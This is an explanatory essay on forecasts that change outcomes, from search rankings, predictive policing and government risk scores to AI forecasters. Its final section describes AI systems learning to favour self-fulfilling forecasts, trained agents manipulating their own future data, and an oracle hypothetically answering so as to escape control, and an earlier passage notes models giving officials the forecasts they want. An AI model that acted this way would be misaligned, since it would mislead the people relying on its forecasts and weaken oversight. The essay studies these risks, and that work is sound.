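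*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) separated the two explanations with a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page unchanged or altered it, for example by swapping the first and second results. The experiment covered about 57,000 searches by just over 80 people over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. On searches where adverts or shopping boxes normally appear, adding these as well cut clicks by 66%.

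If a page gets 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place, a 42% reduction would leave it with about 23 in second place. An algorithm that learns from clicks could wrongly count the roughly 17 extra clicks in first place as evidence that the page was more relevant.

The effect seems to be smaller for adverts. Hardt and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an advert got 21% more clicks in the first slot than in the second. The equivalent gain in the search experiment is about 72%, since a result that gets 58 clicks in second place would get 100 in first.

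The search experiment gives a minimum for Google's performative power over clicks, but only for a small group of participants. Clicking a result also takes little effort, so the experiment doesn't show how far a ranking could change what people buy, believe or vote for.

### The predictive policing loop

Police departments use software to predict where crime will happen. The software can create a loop:

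1. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, because they find offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded.
2. Software trained on these records predicts the most crime in the same places.
3. The department sends more patrols there.
4. The patrols record still more crime, and the software treats the new records as confirmation.

The best-known evidence for the full loop comes from a simulation. Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, to drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, as Lum explains in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Estimates based on health surveys suggest that drug use was much more widespread across the city. Oakland's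 police never used these predictions, so the study shows only what the algorithm would have recommended.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show why the feedback loop can concentrate patrols in one area. In the model, an urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting number of balls of each colour. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B.

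Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the police happen to be. The formula in the paper gives these results for the same two areas:

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% (A's share of the crime) |

In this example, even a modest number of reports prevents the worst outcome, though some distortion remains, as Ensign and colleagues point out. The model assumes that residents report crime equally reliably everywhere. In practice, reporting also depends on how the police behave. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study that found emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee fell by about 22,200 after police officers beat Frank Jude.

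Researchers have observed parts of the loop in the field. After New York's police changed their strategy in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The offence itself is unlikely to have become 21 times as common. This confirms that arrest records depend on where police patrol, but commanders, not an algorithm, chose where to send the patrols.

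The best field test of the software is a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham and Mohler, who co-founded PredPol, analysed the trial with Valasik in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers were randomly given one of two maps showing 20 small areas to patrol, one made by the algorithm and the other by a police analyst. The officers didn't know which map they had.

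Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's areas as inside the analyst's. But arrests per crime were about the same or lower, total arrests in the divisions didn't rise, and the ethnic mix of those arrested didn't change significantly. The simplest explanation for the extra arrests is that the algorithm chose places with more crime. If the patrols added to the crime count, though, dividing arrests by crimes would hide part of their effect on arrests.

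These results don't contradict the Oakland simulation. The Los Angeles algorithm predicted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, whereas few drug offences have a victim who calls the police. The trial also couldn't detect a loop that builds up over months. It switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so any lasting change in the records would have affected both.

Patrols can also prevent crime and so make a forecast false. With average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% under the algorithm's maps and 3.5% under the analyst's, though the difference could be due to chance. The same forecast can therefore reduce crime and increase the share of it that police record, and crime statistics show only the combined result. The companies haven't released their raw data (The Markup, 2021), so independent researchers have rarely been able to investigate further.

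### When doctors and the public act on a warning

Medical predictions can look accurate because doctors acted on them. Fybish and Susnjak offer the withdrawal of life-saving treatment as an illustration rather than a measured case. To use invented numbers, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, although only 60 would die with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, and 95 die. In an audit, the model would appear to have slightly underestimated the risk of death. The hospital couldn't detect the mistake from its records, because no patient with a high score received full treatment.

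A warning that works can make an accurate forecast look wrong. If a model estimates that patients have a 60% risk of returning to hospital, and home visits by nurses cut the risk to 30%, its estimate will look too high. Retraining the model on the new data would lower its estimate to 30%. If the hospital then stopped the visits because the patients looked safe, the risk would return to 60%.

Epidemic forecasts can be self-defeating in the same way. If people stay at home because of a forecast of 100,000 deaths and 20,000 die, the forecast may still have been correct about what would have happened without precautions. But the forecasters can't claim to have saved 80,000 lives, because many people would have stayed at home anyway once their neighbours fell ill.

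### How to detect feedback

The most reliable way to measure whether forecasts change outcomes is to release them at random. A hospital could show doctors the risk scores for a randomly chosen half of its patients, then compare what happens to the two halves. This is harder with a public forecast, since a newspaper can't publish an election forecast to only half its readers. Researchers would have to vary the forecast between regions or over time, which would leave far fewer cases to compare.

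Forecasters can also keep their predictions sealed until the outcome is known, which shows how accurate the predictions are when nobody can react to them. Comparing sealed forecasts with published ones on similar questions would give some idea of the effect of the reaction, which sealed forecasts alone can't measure. In medicine, hiding the scores may not prevent a reaction, because doctors may reach the same gloomy conclusion on their own.

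Cut-offs provide another way to measure a forecast's effect. Suppose a bank charges a higher rate to everyone with a risk score above 50. Borrowers who score 49 and 51 are nearly identical, so if 26% of the first group default and 30% of the second, the higher rate probably caused most of the difference. Researchers have used this method, called regression discontinuity, on a school warning system in Wisconsin. It measures the effect only near the cut-off, and borrowers with a score of 90 may react differently.

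Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show that models that take the old prediction as an extra input can sometimes recover its effect on the outcome from ordinary records. For this to work, the old predictions must have included some randomness or come in steps, such as credit grades, or the old model must have been more complex than the real relationship between the facts and the outcome. All of these approaches require an organisation to save its predictions, because nobody can later work out how they changed outcomes from only the facts about each person and the outcome.

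None of the studies described here tested an AI forecaster like those that caught up with superforecasters in 2026, so the effects they measured may not be the same size for those systems. The IMF study is probably the closest precedent for an AI adviser that many governments consult, and it found harm where countries had few other forecasts.

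## What happens when governments act on AI predictions and advice

Researchers have mostly measured the effects of systems that score individuals, not AI forecasters that answer questions about wars and elections. One of the best known scoring systems is used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports suspected child neglect there, a statistical model calculates a score from 1 to 20, which staff use alongside their own expertise to decide whether to investigate, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) mentions several other official uses. For example, a 1993 US law requires states to predict who will stay unemployed after their regular benefits run out.

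| Where | What the model predicts | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, since 2016 | whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years | whether to investigate a report |
| Wisconsin, 2012–2023 | whether a pupil will finish high school on time | whom to help first |
| US states, under the 1993 law | whether a person will stay unemployed after benefits end | who gets extra job training |
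| Israel | whether a person will develop serious lung disease | who gets a vaccine first |

These forecasts estimate who is at risk but not what would help, so a government can have accurate scores and still achieve nothing with them.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

By 2015, more than half of US public schools had some kind of early warning system for pupils who might drop out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined nearly a decade of records from one of the largest. It worked as follows:

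1. Every year, the state education department trained models on the five most recent groups of pupils whose graduation results it knew.
2. The models used more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, family income, race and the size of the school, to estimate the probability of graduating on time.
3. The department added a margin of error to each estimate, nearly always 0.03 either way. If the whole range was below 0.785, the pupil got a "high risk" label, and if it was all above 0.785, a "low risk" label. The rest were "moderate".
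4. School staff could log in to see the results. About two-thirds of districts did so at least once a year.

The system sorted pupils fairly well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and just under 70% of the high-risk group, which contained about 11% of pupils. If you picked one pupil who graduated and one who didn't, the graduate had the better score about 80% of the time. (Researchers call this figure the AUC, and guessing would give 50%.)

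The predicted chances of graduating were much too low, especially for White pupils. White pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80% got a score of around 0.35, while non-White pupils with the same chance got about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached these White pupils before the non-White pupils, although both groups needed help equally. The department had set up the system partly to reduce racial gaps in graduation.

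Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils whose scores were just above and just below the cut-off for "high risk". For these pupils, the label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could be zero. It could also be large, since 5 points is about the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

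Other tests of early warning systems have also found little benefit. In a US government trial with 73 schools, chronic absence was slightly less common after a year at schools with such a system, but suspensions and low grades didn't change.

A warning can only help if somebody acts on it. Wisconsin's department recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed what to do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. We therefore can't tell whether the extra help failed or many pupils never got any. The label itself could also do harm. A former pupil from Milwaukee told the news site The Markup that with such a list "you're already labeling them" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023).

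### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. From a test group of about 40,000 pupils, they looked at the 11% with the highest predicted risk under each model. Of the pupils selected using the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using the school-level model.

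School-level information predicted graduation so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Within a school, students' test scores and other personal facts were only weakly related to whether they graduated.

The researchers conclude that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate equally. That depends on how the help works. If it adds 5 percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, as the estimate near the cut-off suggests, helping 1,000 pupils produces 50 more graduates, whichever model picked them. But the help might instead rescue one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise have failed to graduate. The full model's group has 390 such pupils per 1,000 and the school-level model's group has 320, so helping 1,000 pupils would produce about 49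 more graduates in the first group and 40 in the second. The data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Choosing pupils by school also misses those who struggle at good schools. But it needs no sensitive data about individuals, and it suggests remedies that a list of individual pupils doesn't, such as smaller classes. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in places with a different geography, such as New York City.

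### Better predictions or more places

An agency with some money to spare can buy better predictions or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared these options using records of German jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. The researchers trained a model to predict how long people would be out of work. Its R² of 0.15 is typical for this kind of task.

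Suppose an employment office has 1,000 new jobseekers, 150 of whom will be out of work for more than a year, and it can offer early interviews to 100 people.

| Option | Long-term unemployed found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| 100 interviews, chosen at random | 15 |
| 100 interviews, chosen by the model | 42 |
| 250 interviews, chosen by the model | 84 |
| 100 interviews, chosen with perfect foresight | 100 |

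The model is worth having because it finds almost three times as many people as random choice. But to find 84 people with only 100 interviews, the office would need a model with an R² of about 0.8, up from 0.15, according to the paper's formula, which assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve. The office could hire more interviewers right away, whereas nobody has come close to that R² for most life outcomes, and part of the error is irreducible.

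Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". Going from no model to a mediocre one helps a lot, and so does perfecting an already excellent model, provided the programme has about as many places as there are people in need. Most real systems fall between these extremes, and for them adding places usually helps more than an equal gain in R².

Perdomo derived a simple rule for a related problem, in which people benefit from help by different amounts and the agency wants the largest total benefit. If a share α of the population can get help, the ratio is:

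value of slightly more places ÷ value of slightly better prediction = √R² ÷ α

If R² is 0.2 and there are places for 5% of people, the ratio is 0.45/0.05 = 9. Adding places is then the better investment unless it costs more than nine times as much as an equal improvement in prediction (measured here by √R²). Improving prediction can be the better investment if it is cheap enough. One extra question on a form might be much cheaper than 150 interviews, though Perdomo points out that better predictions about people usually require more data on them, which costs money and reduces their privacy.

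The rule also assumes that the agency is providing something helpful. Offering tutoring to a pupil who doesn't need it wastes some money, but an investigation can harm a family that has done nothing wrong.

### The case against deciding by predicted risk

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that any system that decides about individuals by predicting their future with machine learning is illegitimate by default. The developer has to show that it avoids a set of recurring flaws:

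- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, as in Wisconsin.
- The model often predicts a stand-in for what really matters.
- The people it is used on differ from the people it learned from.
- Most life outcomes are hard to predict.
- It works worse for some groups, and adjusting the algorithm doesn't remove the causes.
- People can't easily contest its decisions, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the savings.
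- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

*Against Predictive Optimization* describes these flaws as hard to fix with better technology. *AI cannot predict the future* offers a checklist of 27 questions based on them, which developers or critics can apply to a particular system.

The Allegheny tool is a good test because several of these objections apply to it. The county wants to know which children are in danger, but the model predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home. An early version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The developers dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse, as the county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Removal is a better sign of danger, but it is still the agency's own decision.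 If staff are too quick to remove children from poor families, the model learns to give poor families high scores. A high score also makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to a removal, so the score may help cause the removal it predicts.

### Compared with human judgement

Defenders of such tools reply that they should be compared with what staff do without them. In Allegheny, call screeners used to rely on their own judgement, with little guidance on how to use a family's records, and never learned how their decisions had turned out. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, estimate that screeners were then about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child with the same potential for future maltreatment.

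After the county introduced the tool, the overall gap in investigations between Black and White children narrowed from 11 points to about 8. The gap in removals from home within three months roughly halved. For both groups, staff also investigated fewer families unnecessarily and missed fewer children at risk.

This evidence has weaknesses. It compares the years before and after the tool arrived, when other things may also have changed. The researchers judged mistakes by later removals, so their measure has the same flaw as the model's target. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped build the tool.

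A randomised trial of a similar tool avoids most of these problems. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) showed child-protection teams the score for a random selection of reports and withheld it for the rest. The trial had 4,681 observations and tracked injuries through Colorado hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. The share of children who later went to hospital with an injury was 6 percentage points (29%) lower when teams could see the score, although the teams investigated no more families.

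The score helped in an unexpected way. Teams with access to it paid more attention to things the model didn't cover, such as the new allegation itself and which adult had custody. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores than teams without it. Grimon and Mills suggest the score saved staff from piecing together the family's history, which left them more time for the current report. They also estimate that teams with the score did at least as well as the algorithm could have done by itself, though the estimate is imprecise. A rule forcing teams to investigate every child above a certain score would probably not have helped.

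A newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and found a different pattern. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. There was no sign that racial gaps widened. The drop in reports is encouraging, but some of it may be automatic, because children in foster care no longer live with the families that people had reported. The drop also doesn't show whether the children were better off overall.

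These results are evidence against rejecting all risk scores. They are compatible with a presumption against using such scores, because a randomised trial that measures harm to children is the kind of justification a developer ought to provide. But the results support only tools that inform staff who still make the decision. Allegheny goes further by recommending an investigation by default for the highest scores, although supervisors can override the recommendation.

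### When a prediction leads to a penalty

Using a model to detect benefit fraud is harder to justify in this way. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and a model flags 2,000 people, including 500 of the fraudsters. Of the people it flags, 25% are guilty, compared with 1% of all claimants, so it is 25 times better than chance at choosing whom to check. But it also flags 1,500 honest people.

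Wrongly flagging 1,500 honest households to catch 500 fraudsters may be acceptable if a flag leads to a short interview. If a flag stops payments until the claimant proves their innocence, those 1,500 households lose their income, though the model is equally accurate in both cases. Adding capacity to flag more people doesn't solve the problem either. If the agency flags 10,000 people and catches 800 fraudsters, the number of honest people under suspicion rises to 9,200.

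The other objections also apply more strongly to fraud detection than to child protection. An agency finds fraud only where it looks, so a model trained on past cases can repeat earlier prejudices, much as predictive policing can. Past cases may include people who filled in a form wrongly, and a model can't distinguish them from fraudsters if the records don't. Fraudsters also have a strong motive to learn what triggers a flag, whereas a child at risk can't game a score. Trials of child-protection tools can't settle these questions, because the decisions are different and mistakes harm different people.

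### How reliance on an adviser can go wrong

Officials may defer to a computer's answer even when they have reason to doubt it. A two-year study of a child-welfare agency, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that caseworkers relied heavily on algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions. The evidence from Allegheny is more reassuring. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after they began using the tool, but that screeners were less likely to follow incorrect scores caused by a technical fault.

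Allegheny's screeners had the family's records, so they could notice when a score looked odd. An official who asks an AI adviser for the chance of a coup often has no such independent evidence, and may therefore be less likely to catch a faulty forecast.

Overriding a system can also do damage. Grimon and Mills cite research on bail decisions in which judges' overrides of risk scores were less lenient toward Black defendants. Keeping a person in charge therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, and an agency should record overrides and check how they turn out.

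A language model may also give officials the forecast they appear to want. The closest evidence is He's test, in which an invented consensus among analysts made models much less accurate, although the consensus was not the asker's own view. A simple precaution is to ask the question twice, once with each answer presented as the accepted view. If the forecast changes much, neither version should be trusted.

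If many agencies use the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose ten regional health agencies each have a 10% chance of underestimating an epidemic. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same forecast. The average number of mistaken agencies is one in both cases, but when a shared forecast is wrong, no region is prepared, so none can help the others. The IMF study gives some evidence of this risk, since optimistic forecasts did harm in countries where few other forecasters were available. A government could reduce the risk by paying for at least one forecast from a different kind of system, even if that forecast is slightly less accurate.

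Governments may also rely on an AI adviser outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Wisconsin's system had an AUC of 0.86 in early work but 0.80 in use. To guard against a similar drop, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained their model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015. Nearly all the published scores for AI forecasters come from plain questions that resolved within months. A minister who asks one of these systems what a pension reform will do by 2040 is asking for a causal forecast over a period for which it has no track record.

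### Deliberation and power

Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast to having it write your essay. The result may be excellent, but you have missed the thinking. A good scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to consider futures they would rather ignore. Harford (2018) adds in an earlier column, *Why good forecasters become better people*, that people often find it easier to discuss possible futures than to argue about the present. He reports that Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague found that taking part in forecasting reduced political polarisation.

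This is evidence that making forecasts changes the people who make them, but not that it leads to better policy. The effect matters most when officials will have to adapt as events unfold. A cabinet that has spent a day working out how a ceasefire might collapse will probably react faster if it does, whatever probability it assigned to a collapse. Officials lose little by not deliberating over routine questions, such as how many people will claim a benefit next month.

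Harford also quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy*, as saying that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there". This would make prediction a means of power as well as knowledge, and Harford worries that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that may soon make the best forecasts. Véliz's remark is literally true only when a prediction must be certain, since the superforecasters predicted wars and elections well without causing them. But it fits public agencies, which can act on their own predictions. A county that predicts a child's removal also decides on the investigation that may lead to it, and the family has no comparable power over the county.

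Governments can also gain from forecasts that are cheap and scored for accuracy. *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a forum post on automated forecasting, argues that these bots could give policymakers trustworthy and impartial probabilities. "Impartial" is optimistic, for the reasons above. But a government that records numerical forecasts can at least find out which advisers are usually right, which it can't do if they only say there is "a fair chance". Smaller governments that can't afford a team of superforecasters stand to gain the most.

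Officials can keep much of the benefit of deliberation by writing down their own forecasts and reasons before they see the AI's. If their forecast is 20% and the AI's is 60%, they have a specific disagreement to discuss. This also makes deference easier to spot, because the record shows how much officials changed their forecasts and whether the changes made them more accurate.

### Checks before and after adoption

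Before adopting a system, an agency should compare it with the simplest alternative that could do the same job. In Wisconsin, that would have been a list of schools. For German jobseekers, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that a four-level decision tree, which fits on one sheet of paper, identified 1% to 8% fewer of the people most at risk than their complex model did. An agency might accept that loss in exchange for a rule that every caseworker can understand.

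A system that forecasts many subjects also needs a separate public record for each type of question. Suppose an AI adviser has a Brier score of 0.05 on 900 economic questions and 0.25 on 100 questions about armed conflict. Its overall score of 0.07 looks impressive, but on conflict it has done no better than answering 50% every time. The record should separate short-term forecasts from long-term ones for the same reason.

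The agency also has to test whether decisions improve, because accurate predictions alone don't ensure that they will. Such a test is often feasible. Researchers would need about 2,500 pupils, half of them chosen at random to get the label, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 70% to 75%. Wisconsin gave roughly 7,000 pupils in each year group a high-risk label. A trial in a single year could therefore have shown whether the label helped pupils graduate, which was still unclear after nearly a decade of ordinary records. When schools can't help everyone on the list, allocating some of the places by lottery is no less fair than using an unproven score, though withholding a warning may seem unfair. A government can't run a trial for a one-off decision such as a declaration of war, so it has to rely much more on argument and on evidence from similar cases.

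People also need a way to challenge decisions about themselves. According to an Associated Press report carried by the Pulitzer Center, families in Allegheny and their lawyers aren't allowed to know their scores, so they can't tell what part the algorithm played. For an appeal to work, the agency would have to disclose that it used a score and which facts went into it, and give someone the authority to correct errors in those facts. Appeals would also show the agency some of its false alarms, but would reveal almost nothing about the cases it missed, because a family that staff decided not to investigate may never learn that anyone reported it. The agency has to follow up a random sample of people with low scores to find those cases.

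## Why a forecaster might favour forecasts that make themselves true

An agency that checks only how accurate its forecasts are can miss cases where publishing a forecast made it come true. If several forecasts of the same event would each come true once published, some will score better than others, and training that rewards good scores may favour those. The forecast would then determine what happens, although the developers asked only for a prediction.

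### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose depositors read an AI system's forecast of whether their bank will fail this month, and withdraw more money the worse the forecast is. A published risk of 30% leads to an actual risk of 30%, 60% leads to 60%, and 98% leads to 98%. All three forecasts are fixed points. If the published risk is p and the actual risk is q, the expected Brier score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

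The first term is the forecast's own error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is right.

| Published risk | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |
| 100% | 98.5% | 0.015 |

An honest forecast matches the actual probability of a run, p, so its average score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. Of the three honest forecasts, 98% scores best by far. A system trained to get the lowest score would therefore do best by announcing a 98% chance of a run, and a calibration check would not reveal a problem.

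The score rewards certainty, whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. If the lowest fixed point were 1% instead of 30%, a forecast of 1% would have an expected penalty of only 0.0099, so the best-scoring forecast would also save the bank.

The last row of the table shows that the best-scoring forecast need not be honest. Announcing that failure is certain frightens a few more depositors and raises the actual risk to 98.5%. The forecast is then 1.5 percentage points too high, which adds about 0.0002 to the score, but the outcome is easier to predict, which subtracts about 0.0048.

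### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, can reward dishonesty once forecasts influence outcomes, even if people react weakly and there is only one fixed point (a forecast that matches the probability it produces). If the response function is a random smooth curve, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is 0% or 100%.

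For the Brier score, a little calculus shows the direction of the error. Let s be the slope of the response function R at the published forecast p. If the best-scoring forecast lies between 0 and 1, it satisfies:

p − R(p) = s × (p − ½)

The best-scoring forecast is more extreme than the truth when people's reactions reinforce the forecast (s is positive), and too close to 50% when their reactions work against it.

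Suppose that 80% is the only fixed point and each extra ten points of published risk add two points of actual risk. The honest forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16. A forecast of 90% raises the actual risk to 82% and has a better (lower) expected score of 0.154, so the system would exaggerate the risk by eight points.

Because p is at most ½ away from ½, the error can't exceed s/2, where s is now the steepest slope of the response function. If s is below 1, the forecast also can't be further than s/(2(1 − s)) from the fixed point. With a slope of 0.2, these limits are 10 and 12.5 percentage points. For scoring rules in general, the error can't exceed L_f × L_G ÷ γ. L_f is the strongest influence the forecast can have, L_G is the steepest rate at which an honest forecaster's expected score can change with the forecast, and γ is the minimum curvature of this score.

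Errors of this size are common in simulations. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 948 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, equivalent to overstating the probability of one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven.

A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. If the designer knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence, some rule will keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer wants. But any such rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even where an honest forecast wins, the rule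 favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the bank-run problem remains.

### Oracles and the Predict-O-Matic

AI safety researchers came to this problem by studying oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can influence people through its answers, even though it seems safer than a system that acts by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes the worst case, a superintelligent oracle that gets its highest reward by escaping human control. Such an oracle would give whichever answer led people to release it. The bank example needs much weaker assumptions, since an ordinary accuracy score is enough to create the problem.

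In October 2019 the researcher Abram Demski explored that weaker case in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. The staff of a company argue about what their general-purpose prediction machine will do. An intern points out that several predictions might each make themselves true, so the machine will somehow have to choose between them. A mathematician answers that training merely moves the machine's outputs towards what was observed, and that this may lead to a self-fulfilling prediction or may cycle forever. Demski didn't intend any of the characters to be completely right.

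Forum user John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor would have no special awareness of itself. It would not know its own forecast until it had made one, so it could not look for forecasts that would make themselves true. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that training favours simple models, and that it is simpler for a model to reuse its prediction machinery to represent itself than to store the same information twice.

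Self-awareness may matter less than this exchange suggests. Demski described a person who often does whatever the machine predicts. The first predictions make that person's behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without anyone looking for one. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, adds that a system could also go wrong if it believes that a forecaster who is always right exists, but doesn't recognise that forecaster as itself.

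### What Krueger and colleagues trained

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether small learning systems would change their own data to make their task easier. In the simplest test, a system repeatedly predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the system predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became trivial to predict. The system could improve its later score by accepting a worse one now.

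With ordinary training, the system learned to predict zero and did not learn the trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned the trick. Copies were still scored on prediction error, but those that happened to make their own future predictions easier were more likely to survive.

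Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but costs a full point in the next. The researchers rewarded the agent only for the current round, so it should always have defected. Under population-based training it often cooperated, so it had learned to improve its future position. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training. They rarely varied their behaviour, so cooperation usually followed earlier cooperation, and the points earned by the earlier move made cooperating seem more rewarding than it was.

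The third experiment simulated a news website. A small neural network chose articles for simulated users, who became more interested in a topic when they saw articles about it and used the site more or less often depending on what it offered. Population-based training improved the network's accuracy faster, and also sped up changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users. The effect appeared only in networks that were right more than 60% of the time.

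The researchers also tried to remedy this by rotating the copies through separate environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had made. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not on the news website. The systems were all tiny, and the researchers had programmed the simulated users to change, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in practice. They do show that a system can acquire the tendency without planning, and that a change in the training procedure is enough to bring it out.

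### When a real system would acquire the tendency

Most forecasts have too little influence for this to matter. An event can have more than one fixed point only if, over some range, its actual probability rises at least as fast as the published one. Bank runs, currency crises and panic buying might meet this condition, but a forecast of next month's inflation almost certainly doesn't. When the influence is weaker, a forecaster can still gain by exaggerating, but the resulting error is at most half the rate at which the actual probability rises with the published one. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the actual probability by a tenth of a point, the error is at most half a percentage point.

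Whether a system favours self-fulfilling forecasts also depends on how it is trained. If developers train it on questions that have already been resolved, its forecasts can't affect the answers, and a forecast of 98% for a bank that survived gets a bad score. In the discussion of Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden argued that training would favour self-fulfilling forecasts if they could affect the outcomes used to score them. He agreed that a model trained only on unaffected data and then frozen probably wouldn't learn to favour them. Such a model could still start a run by accident. If its best estimate of the bank's risk were 65%, publishing that figure would push the actual risk towards 98%.

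Training on live outcomes can work in two ways. One is to move each forecast towards what happened. A system that starts at 40% will then drift down to 30%, and one that starts at 70% will drift up to 98%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer, because the result depends on the starting point rather than on which fixed point scores best. The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different forecasts and repeats those that earned the most reward. After trying both 30% and 98% on enough banks, it would learn to forecast 98%.

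Developers could reproduce the second process without noticing. Suppose a company has two frozen models, one that publishes 30% for shaky banks and one that publishes 98%. After a year, the alarming model has the better average score, about 0.02 against the cautious model's 0.21, so the company keeps it. The company has selected between the models much as population-based training does, even though neither model learned from live outcomes. Competitions that rank AI forecasters on live questions also encourage this kind of selection, though few people are likely to change their behaviour because of a forecast on a leaderboard.

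Markets add a financial motive that doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose an operator buys contracts at 30 cents that pay $1 if the bank fails, then publishes a 98% risk of failure. If publishing the forecast raises the actual risk to 98%, the expected profit is 68 cents per contract. If it raises the risk only to 50%, the forecast is badly wrong, but the operator still makes 20 cents per contract on average. This can happen even if the AI system has no tendency to favour forecasts that make themselves true, because the operator can choose which forecasts to publish.

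Oesterheld and colleagues show that prices in a model prediction market end up close to a fixed point if every trader is small, because no trader can gain much by moving the outcome. This protection would weaken if many traders followed the same AI forecaster.

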